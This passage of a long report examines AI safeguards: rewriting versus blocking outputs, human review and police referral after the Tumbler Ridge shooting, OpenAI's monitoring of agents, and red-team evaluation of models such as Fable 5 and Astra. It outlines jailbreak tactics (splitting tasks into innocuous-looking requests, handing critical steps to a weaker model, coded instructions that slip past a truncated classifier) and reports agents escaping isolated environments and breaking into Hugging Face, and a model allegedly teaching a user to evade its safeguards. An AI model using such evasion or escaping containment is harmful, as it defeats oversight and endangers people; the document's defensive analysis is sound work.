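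Rewriting takes time, and even answers that need no rewrite are delayed, because the system must check the whole answer before showing any of it. If the assistant writes 50 tokens a second, a 200-token answer takes four seconds. The check adds half a second, so every parent waits at least 4.5 seconds for the first word. One rewrite of the same length, with its own check, raises the wait to nine seconds, and two raise it to 13.5.

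Because most drafts are sound, the editor will rewrite many answers that needed no change. Suppose 10 of the assistant's 10,000 daily drafts are faulty, and the system repairs nine. If the detector also flags 1% of the sound drafts, the editor rewrites about 100 good answers, and if 5% of those rewrites are worse than the originals, it damages about five. A company that counts only repairs would miss this damage, so it should also measure how many sound drafts the editor damages, how many edited outputs still work as code or data, how many faults survive the second check, and how much delay the loop adds.

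Tags show users where text has been masked, but users often cannot tell that an answer has been rewritten, because a smooth rewrite looks like the model's own view. The objections to Fable 5's hidden limits apply here too. The company should tell the user when it has removed something she asked for, though it need not announce that it corrected a refund date. It should also keep both versions so that a reviewer can compare them.

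### When to block instead

Editing is unsuitable when the forbidden content is the whole point of an answer. A recipe for a nerve agent with two steps removed still contains most of the method, and an attacker who asks again may get a version with different steps missing. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university policy assistant that divides cases sensibly, automatically correcting minor violations in a draft and rejecting drafts with major ones. When it rejects a question as outside its scope, it looks for related questions that it can answer and offers them as links.

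Actions need a stricter limit than text, because nobody can edit a payment after it has gone out. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a safeguard for agents that operate a computer. The safeguard checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out and gives a reason if it rejects one. The agent can then propose something else, up to a fixed number of times. If none passes, the system ends the task and records the final block.

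Blocking is also better when the system has no reliable source for a correction. If the assistant cannot access the refund policy, a rewrite only replaces one guess with another, and the company may have to honour whatever the parent reads. If the response is blocked, she sees the fixed message instead and has to call the support team.

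## Escalating a case to a person

A pupil asks the chemistry tutor which products under her kitchen sink are the most poisonous. She may be making a safety poster, or she may be thinking of harming herself. A classifier's score cannot establish which is true, and blocking or rewriting the tutor's answer would not get her help if she needs it. A trained reviewer who reads the rest of the conversation is more likely to work out why she asked.

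Ambiguous intent is too common to justify human review every time. The reason to involve a person is much stronger when someone's life may be at risk or when an AI agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting a school's records. Repeated attempts are another good reason, because a user who asks for part of a forbidden method in each of five conversations may never trigger a block, even though the five requests together can show a clear purpose.

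### What the person can decide

In a live review, the system holds an answer or an action until somebody approves it. This suits agents better than chats, because a payment can usually be delayed by a few minutes, but a pupil who wants help with homework usually won't wait that long. When ChatGPT pauses an agent's task and asks the user to check it, the user is the reviewer. The user can catch the model's mistakes, but this check doesn't stop a user who wants the agent to do something harmful.

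Live review also needs reviewers with time to spare. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a standard formula gives the average wait before a single reviewer starts on a case:

**average wait = review time × u / (1 − u)**

Here *u* is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. With three-minute reviews, ten cases an hour keep her busy half the time, and the average wait is three minutes. At 16 cases an hour the wait is 12 minutes, and at 19 it is 57 minutes.

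Most review therefore happens after the system has sent or blocked the answer. The reviewer checks whether that decision was right and whether to warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. OpenAI, for example, warns people who try to make ChatGPT produce sexual material involving children, suspends them for 24 hours and permanently bans them for repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

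Companies that build on OpenAI's models face a harsher rule. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that OpenAI may block the identifier a company assigns to a user if that user makes suspicious requests about biology or chemistry. All later GPT-5 requests with that identifier fail, and OpenAI cannot currently unblock it. After repeated violations, OpenAI can cut off the whole organisation's access. A company that runs a chemistry tutor is unusually likely to face such blocks, so it should review suspicious accounts itself before OpenAI acts.

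In the most serious cases, the company may notify someone outside, such as a parent, an ambulance service or the police.

### From trigger to appeal

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews flagged ChatGPT activity. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer examines the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time. Access to this material is limited and confidential. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation or send it for closer review.

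If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, a second group investigates in more depth and rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The post sets no time limit for any of these steps. OpenAI has one for alerts about its own models' behaviour during training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a sensible default for a training run, since a needless pause wastes only money and time.

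The tutor company needs a default for each kind of case. It might choose these:

| Case | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is about to delete a class's records | The teacher | 10 minutes | The agent does not delete them |
| A held answer could serve homework or a weapon | A trained reviewer | 5 minutes | The pupil gets a fixed message |
| One account has three weapons flags in a month | A senior reviewer | 1 day | Stricter thresholds apply to the account |
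| A pupil may be in danger | The company's child-safety lead | 15 minutes | The alert goes to a deputy, then to the school |

No automatic decision is safe when a pupil is in danger, so if no one answers an alert, it has to go to another person. By then, the tutor should have shown the pupil a helpline number.

ChatGPT users can appeal against a ban. An appeal is most useful if it goes to somebody who did not make the first decision, and that person needs the same evidence the first reviewer had. The company should also use reviewers' decisions to improve its policy. If reviewers dismiss 90 of 100 flags about cleaning products, it should rewrite the rule on household chemicals and retrain the classifier.

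### How many reviewers this takes

The classifier in the earlier base-rate example produced about 5,100 flags from 10 million exchanges, and only 95 of the flags were right. Suppose this is one day's traffic and a reviewer spends three minutes on each flag:

**5,100 × 3 minutes = 15,300 minutes = 255 hours**

If one person can read carefully for six hours a day, the company needs 43 reviewers on duty each day and about 60 on staff to cover weekends. They would spend 2.7 hours reading for every harmful exchange they confirmed.

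Reviewers who read a random tenth of the flags need about 26 hours and find only nine or ten of the 95 harmful exchanges. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find dangerous users, though it works well for measuring how often flags are right.

**Ranking by severity.** Reading the 1,000 most severe flags takes 50 hours. If 80 of the 95 harmful exchanges are in that group, reviewers find eight times as many as with the sample for about twice the work. They miss the 15 that were ranked too low, perhaps because a user described violence without naming a victim or a date.

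Reviewers can group flags by account. If the flags come from 2,000 accounts and each account takes five minutes, the work falls to 167 hours. Reviewers can also notice repeated attempts from the same account. But they will miss a person who spreads the attempts over several accounts, and if a whole class shares one login, thirty pupils' clumsy questions can look like the work of one determined attacker.

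Combining the methods works better than using any one alone. Reviewers could spend eight minutes on each of the 400 most worrying accounts and five minutes on each of 200 chosen at random from the other 1,600. This would take 70 hours, or 12 reviewers a day. If they found two dangerous accounts among the 200, there would probably be about 16 among the 1,600, and the company would know that its ranking needed improvement.

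A better classifier saves reviewers' time without leaving more flags unread. The Indian Express reports that in early tests, OpenAI's new detector for images of child abuse flagged 48% fewer images and found the same number of abusive ones. The same reduction would cut review time in the example from 255 hours to about 133.

### Automated checks before a person

OpenAI also runs several automated checks before a case reaches its staff. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes layers of protection from research to release. Models under development run in isolated environments. OpenAI then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its own staff use them. After release, it aims to protect against misuse and misaligned behaviour at scale.

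Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had explained in more detail how it monitors AI agents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes on the model's activations screen the activity first and are set to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to examine the evidence. For its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of the coding tool Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the AI reviewer.

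People get involved when this process finds evidence that may require action. In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The early alert is encouraging, but OpenAI had designed the system with this incident in mind.

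OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity its probes pass and sends it for further review, to check what the probes miss. In the base-rate example, 5% of a day's traffic would be 500,000 exchanges. People would need 25,000 hours to read them, so this kind of sampling is practical only with an automated reviewer.

Anthropic also uses offline monitoring, which could help with ambiguous security work if reviewers can see an account's history. But its July 2026 post on cybersecurity safeguards does not explain who reviews cases or when Anthropic closes an account, so outsiders have less information for judging its process than they do for OpenAI's.

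### Users in crisis

Far too many users talk about suicide for a person to answer every case. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, OpenAI estimated in late 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users, or hundreds of thousands of people, had chats with signs of suicidal planning or intent. At three minutes each, answering even 200,000 such chats a week would take 10,000 hours, so the model has to give the first response. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm the situation, show local crisis services and, in the most serious cases, direct the user to emergency help.

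Reviewers handle a small number of cases involving teenagers. Parents who have linked their account to their child's cannot read the child's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them by email, text message or phone notification if the system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress. The notice gives only the information parents need to keep the child safe. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says the company may also involve the police in rare cases of acute distress among under-18s. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive such notices.

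An outside test suggests the alerts can fail. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of technology, held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders from more than a dozen test accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that no account produced a timely alert, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account can take hours and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said some accounts had been linked long enough. The sample is small, but an alert that comes only after weeks of conversations is of little use to a parent whose child is in immediate danger.

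### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home and six people at a secondary school, then apparently shot herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They closed the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral.

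Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, says that the user had described scenes of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. If so, the trigger and the review worked, so a better classifier or more reviewers would probably not have changed the outcome. The weak point was the rule for referring cases to the police. The attack came eight months later, so a reviewer who took the threat seriously could still have decided it was not imminent.

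OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary explains that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method or a time, and says the company would refer the same account today. OpenAI began revising the rule several months before her letter, so probably before the shooting, but this did not lead it to refer the account in time. A company that loosens such a rule should apply the new version to the cases it narrowly decided not to refer under the old one.

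OpenAI tries to detect banned users who return, but it found the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. It promised better detection of repeat offenders, a direct contact point for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, so a report might have added little, but it might also have changed their view of the risk.

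Families of the victims have sued OpenAI. British Columbia followed in September, alleging that the company failed to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. Journalists have since made further allegations about the chats. One report alleges that ChatGPT taught the shooter to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). Another alleges that it gave her advice about weapon accessories, according to November's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026). If these allegations are true, both the referral rule and the model's answers failed, and reporting more users would fix only part of the problem.

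### Whether to report more users

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026, or just over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown. The total alone is not enough to judge whether OpenAI reports too many people or too few.

The argument for reporting more is that banning a dangerous user takes away one tool but doesn't warn the people around her. The company may also be the only party that knows what she wrote. But after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and the family, and that reporting raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in defending its decision, but violence is so rare that wrongful reports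 are a serious problem.

Suppose 1,000 accounts contain alarming talk of violence and five of the users will attack someone. A strict rule refers 50 accounts to the police, including those of two attackers. A looser rule refers 500, including those of four attackers. The looser rule gives police the chance to stop two more attackers but reports 448 more people who would have hurt nobody. Many readers would accept that trade-off if the police made a discreet inquiry, but far fewer would if they sent armed officers to people's homes.

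Reporting can also discourage people from asking for help. A teenager with violent thoughts who expects ChatGPT to call the police may keep them to herself, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can direct her to support. There are no figures on the size of this effect, so it justifies caution but is only a weak reason not to report a credible threat.

Some measures avoid part of the conflict between safety and privacy. Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, argues that treating the two as opposites can hide designs that serve both. One example is OpenAI's notices to parents, which leave out the transcript. In October 2026 the company announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence. OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats, and it plans to tell the parents if the user is a teenager, according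 to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*. These steps are easier to reverse than a police report, so they suit doubtful cases better, but they can't replace a report when the threat is credible.

TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and data from the second half of 2026. The most useful figures would be how many referrals the police considered justified and how many cases that reviewers declined to refer later led to violence.

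The tutor company knows which school each pupil attends, so it can agree with each school in advance on a staff member to call. OpenAI usually lacks this option. The staff member may know the pupil and can speak to her the same day. The company can then call the police only for threats that cannot wait for the school to answer.

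## Testing the complete system before release

A classifier, a fallback and a review team can each work as designed and still fail when a company puts them together. Suppose the tutor company tests its classifier on short questions, and the classifier catches nearly all the forbidden ones. To save money, the company then sets up the finished product to send the classifier only the last 1,000 words of each conversation. An attacker can agree a code with the tutor at the start of a long chat and use it at the end, and the classifier won't receive the messages that explain the code.

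The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) warns that safeguards that work on their own can fail when combined. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding software can help an attacker as much as a jailbreak does. Testers therefore have to attack the product as users will get it.

### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a general procedure. The institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, and its five steps are:

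1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and write down why.

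The tutor company might require that a beginner with a pupil's account and a week to spare be unable to get a working method for making a nerve agent. Its list of safeguards would include the classifiers, the school's control over who gets an account, and regular retraining on new jailbreaks.

The company should write the requirement before it runs any tests, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose one that the system has already met. The five steps contain no pass mark, so the company also has to decide how much resistance is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

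### Choosing the target tasks

"Making a nerve agent" is too broad to test directly, so testers choose narrower tasks that an attacker would need help with. The tasks should cover different stages of the work, since a jailbreak that gets advice on equipment may fail on the chemistry. The model must also be able to do each task without safeguards, because otherwise a failed attack is no evidence that the safeguards work.

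To test Fable 5, Anthropic wrote cyber tasks such as exploiting vulnerabilities, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. It designed each task so that models as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete it. Therefore, when an attack on Fable 5 failed, the likely reason was a refusal or a block.

### What each configuration shows

Testers can attack the model alone, a safeguard alone or the whole system, and each test answers a different question.

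| What they test | What the result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A version of the model trained not to refuse | Whether the model can do the harmful task | How hard it is to get that help from the product |
| The released model without outside safeguards | How well its trained refusals resist attack | Whether a classifier would catch the failures |
| One classifier on recorded exchanges | Which known harmful and harmless exchanges it flags | How attackers would adapt to it |
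| The full system, used through the product | How much harmful help a user could get | Which safeguard did the work |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model without outside safeguards. Astra refused 97.3% of jailbreak attempts in the high-risk biology set, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. The gap exaggerates how weak Sol was in use, because attacker models had written the prompts to get past earlier GPT models and Sol had classifiers around it in production. Astra's score is more convincing, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training.

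Anthropic checked Fable 5's cyber safeguards on 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, and the safeguards flagged 407. This is good coverage, but the model was not trying to hide what it was doing. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done some useful work before then.

Two layers, such as an editor and its checker, may miss the same attacks, so multiplying their separate miss rates can understate how many get past both. If each lets through 10% of attacks, the combined share could be 1% if their failures are independent, or as much as 10% if they miss the same ones. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike. Measuring how well this works requires testing the two together.

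A test of the full system can miss a weak classifier. If the model refuses every attack, the classifier has no harmful outputs to catch. The company might then discover the weakness only after replacing the model with one that refuses less often.

The instructions a company gives the model in its product can change test results. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests without its production classifiers. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them through the API with no instructions, and to 99.53% with the Claude app's instructions. The tutor company would write its own instructions, so neither figure would apply to its product.

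### Rules for success and grading

Testers and developers will argue over what counts as a break unless they fix the rules first. Cunningham and colleagues used this procedure:

1. A model without safeguards answers eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
2. A language model turns those answers into rubrics, which are lists of the details a harmful answer would contain.
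3. A tester develops one jailbreak strategy and submits the answers it produces.
4. A language model grades each answer several times against the rubric. The answer passes if it scores at least half of what the unprotected model scored.
5. If more than five of the eight answers pass, the strategy counts as a high-risk vulnerability.

If the unprotected model's answer to a question earns 16 points, for example, a tester's answer needs 8 to meet the standard. A strategy that meets the standard on at least six questions is a high-risk vulnerability.

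The halfway mark is a practical compromise. An answer can contain half the details but lack the step that makes the method work, or include that step but omit a dozen trivial details. Language models also write and apply the rubrics, so a company that copies this procedure should have experts check a sample of the grades, especially those near the halfway mark.

Testers can check the results of cyber tasks more conclusively than a nerve agent recipe, because they can safely run a program to see whether it works but can't safely follow the recipe. In Anthropic's automated test of Fable 5.1, software checks whether an attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting a victim's files.

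A test's main result can depend on how success is defined. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on most of the target questions, but Cunningham and colleagues make a narrower claim about the production system, that no jailbreak got it to answer all eight questions in half as much detail as the unprotected model. Testers did find one strategy that got answers to at least six, which arguably makes it universal.

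In a system with a fallback model, graders also have to check which model wrote the answer. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a bypass claimed after Fable 5's launch and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5.

Attacks that use two models are the hardest to grade. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic ruled that one was permitted. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and Anthropic's policy allowed each request on its own. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps.

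Anthropic did not count the four exploits as failures of its safeguards, because it expects weaker models to achieve comparable results unaided. That may well be right. Testers could check by giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable 5.1's help, but Anthropic does not report such a comparison. If the weaker model failed alone, the exploits would be evidence of a way around the safeguards.

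### Whether the newer classifiers are harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues tested four designs under these grading rules. The table adds a 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. Each interval contains the underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well, assuming that every query had the same small, independent chance of success.

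| System | Queries | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production system's rate is 73% lower than the last generation's, but the intervals around the two rates overlap widely. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only 3.7 findings. If the two systems were equally hard to break, the production system would have had at most one of the 14 findings about 15% of the time. If its measured rate held, the production system would need about 1.6 million queries, eight times the current number, before the two intervals stopped overlapping.

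The evidence is somewhat better for the three newer designs as a group. They all read the response along with its prompt, and they had a combined 8 findings in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the last generation, a result at least this favourable would occur a little under 5% of the time.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty, because the queries were not independent. Testers sent the production system 198,000 queries in about 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many must have been small variations on the same idea. A hundred versions of one bad idea are much weaker evidence than a hundred different ideas. One unusually skilled tester could also have changed the result.

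The team counted queries only from testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the programme for other purposes. This filter is reasonable, but it depends on the classifier being tested, so it would also remove the queries of a tester whose attacks nearly always got through.

The test conditions also changed. For the two newest designs, the team replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their rubrics. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Better information and a larger prize should have made breaks easier to find, so the new systems may be stronger than the rates suggest. But the lower pay for partial attacks gave a tester with only six answers less reason to submit them. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the last-generation test to Sonnet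 4.5 in the production test.

The fairest comparison is between the two-stage cascade and the production system, because both used the revised rules. The production system had one finding in 198,000 queries, and at the cascade's rate it would have had 1.7. That difference is no real evidence that the production system is harder to break, although the production system uses much less compute.

The time needed to find a break doesn't prove that the production system is stronger either. The only high-risk finding against it took 30 hours, longer than the quickest finding against any other design. But the quickest of 13 findings will usually take less time than a single finding, even if the systems are equally strong.

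Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which is the strongest reason not to rely on these counts. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the same experts attacked the production system.

### Testing Fable 5

Anthropic used several groups of testers for Fable 5's cyber safeguards. They differed in what they attacked and how long they had.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
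|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
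| Trajectory Labs | Mainly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | One exploit in the Firefox browser, plus simpler tasks |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |

The UK institute combined manual and automated attacks with probing by cybersecurity experts. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They then extended it to tasks in which the model uses tools over many turns, but could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute said these results were interim and came from a compressed testing period, and it warned against using them to compare Fable 5 with other models. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

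The bounty's 100,000 attempts are limited evidence about Fable 5, because participants made them against Opus 4.8. That model had the same classifier as Fable 5 but needed a separately trained probe. The private bounty used Fable 5, but Anthropic's identity checks and the short schedule kept the number of attempts low. Participants in the bounties had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

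Anthropic's automated attacker did not have that last restriction. It was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to be helpful without refusing, and it could rewind or restart after a block and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker and tasks were the same each time, these results are good evidence that Fable 5 gives much less help with such tasks.

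The comparison is weaker evidence that Fable 5's classifiers are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because Fable 5 also has a much wider safety margin. Anthropic compared the three models with the safeguards each had in use, and did not set their classifiers to flag the same share of ordinary conversations.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Its staff replayed known jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and ran automated searches for new ones. The known jailbreaks and their variations produced no successful exploit on the benchmark. The searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI says it put mitigations in place.

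One measured part of this work took about 200,000 hours of computing on graphics processors, counting only the model under attack. Computing time doesn't show how many different ideas the attackers tried. OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks the attackers found or how often these worked, so its results can't be compared with Anthropic's 5%.

Four private firms also attacked the system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required a jailbreak to unlock behaviour that the policy forbids while leaving the model able to do the work. The second condition is sensible, because some ways of disguising a request make a model much less capable. However, the firms' result does not rule out jailbreaks that produce poorer but still harmful answers.

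SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra on both harmful and harmless requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%, an increase that a test made up only of attacks would not have shown.

### What different testers find

Automated attackers are good at trying many versions of an attack and repeating the same test on every model. They can also use information that outsiders don't have. OpenAI's attackers had access to Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which may be why they found jailbreaks that the four firms did not. Automated attackers are therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but their success rate may overstate what an ordinary user could achieve.

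A fixed list of known jailbreaks takes the least effort to run and is the easiest test to pass. The unnamed partner got nothing harmful from Fable 5 with 30 public jailbreaks, but the UK institute needed only hours to develop one that worked. The partner's result shows that Anthropic had blocked known attacks, which is worth checking, but it gives almost no evidence of how the system handles a new one.

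Skilled people are better at changing the plan when an attack fails. Trajectory Labs used a second model to finish the work that Fable 5.1 would not do, and the UK institute's testers adapted a method for getting single answers into an attack on longer tasks. Such people are scarce and expensive. A public bounty reaches many more testers, but the developer may learn little from most of their attempts.

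Outsiders also have less reason than the developer's staff to assume that a safeguard works, and a government institute has the further advantage of not selling the product. But Anthropic published the UK institute's findings in its own system card, and the institute had too little time before release to finish its work.

Testers' access matters as much as their skill. OpenAI told its outside firms which layer had blocked them, so they could look for weak points more systematically than a customer could. Participants in Anthropic's bounties had less freedom than a paying API user, who can automate attacks and restart conversations. A developer should give some testers exactly a customer's access, to learn what a customer could do, and give others more, to find faults sooner.

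A sensible order for the tutor company is to run public jailbreaks automatically, fix the failures they expose, and then pay a few skilled testers to attack the product for a week. Otherwise, the testers would waste most of that week rediscovering published attacks.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

If testers make *n* independent attempts and all of them fail, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible success rate, with 95% confidence, at about:

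**3 / n**

For the 2,000 failed submissions in Fable 5's private bounty, this gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the chance that an attempt succeeds. An attacker with that chance on each attempt would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The bounty's results are therefore compatible with a system that a persistent attacker would probably break. The submissions were also not independent, so the true limit could be higher.

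A report that testers did not break a system means that those people, with the access they had, did not break that version in the time available. This is better evidence of how much effort an attack would take than of whether one is possible. If strong testers fail for several weeks, most attackers will probably fail too, unless somebody gives them a working method.

Anthropic said it expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfectly robust. The UK institute's results fit that claim for long tasks, which its testers could not reliably complete in about two days, but not for single questions, where the testers got past the safeguards within hours. Whether that matters depends on the attacker. One answer about a vulnerability may help an experienced attacker, while a beginner would need the model to carry out most of the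 attack.

The tutor company's requirement concerns a beginner who has a week. If skilled testers fail to get a usable method in a week, the company has good reason to think a beginner working alone would fail too. That reasoning no longer holds once an expert publishes a jailbreak that beginners can copy.

### Testing again after a change

A new jailbreak is one reason to test the system again. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed newly discovered ways around safeguards and new software for running agents among the outside developments that can change what users get from a model. The company's own changes are also reasons to retest, including a new model, a retrained classifier, a different threshold or new instructions.

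Varying old jailbreaks, as OpenAI does, is a better test than replaying them word for word, which can miss weaknesses that remain. Trajectory Labs developed its Firefox attack on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch version. A replay of the original attack might have failed, wrongly suggesting that Anthropic had fixed the weakness.

Developers can also train a system to pass their tests without making it much safer. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on artificial benchmarks can fit a system too closely to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular human red-teaming. It also helps to keep some attacks out of training, as OpenAI did with one of its attackers.

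When a test changes, new scores can't be compared directly with old ones. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from its automated test, added seven and replaced the model that checks for cheating. It then ran the new test eight times on each of four models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. If Anthropic had compared Fable 5.1's new score with the 5% from June, it couldn't have told whether a difference came from the model or the test.

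Each retest should include harmless requests, because a fix that stops an attack may also block homework questions. The tutor company can run its automated attacks and a set of pupils' ordinary questions after every change. If it replaces the main model, it should hire people to attack the system again, since the new model may phrase harmful answers in ways that are new to the classifier.

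## Turning a discovered weakness into a working safeguard

In the earlier example, a red-teamer found in March that one style of phrasing got a forbidden answer in 40 of 50 tries, but the tutor company still put its product on sale in April. Even the retraining in June will help little if the new classifier catches only the phrasing she wrote down.

### Why a known weakness stays open

Developers sometimes release a system with weaknesses they know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the system card that the UK AI Security Institute had already developed a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a developer that waited for a perfect system would probably never release one. Accepting a weakness is reasonable if exploiting it takes great skill, other safeguards limit the harm and somebody has to fix it by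 a set date, but the tutor company had only set a date.

Other weaknesses remain unfixed even though they are public knowledge. The testing non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models, according to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro, although other developers already defend against the same techniques.

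These counts also show why blocking only the reported prompt achieves so little. On Grok, a random search through 1,000 combinations found 63 universal jailbreaks, or about one in 16. If xAI, Grok's maker, had blocked just one of them, an attacker choosing combinations at random would still have needed about 16 tries on average to find one that worked.

A repair can also miss some of the products that use the model. Suppose the tutor company adds its new classifier to the website but forgets the mobile app, which sends questions to the model through a different cloud platform. Pupils who use the app can still get the forbidden answer. The company may not notice, because its testers use the website.

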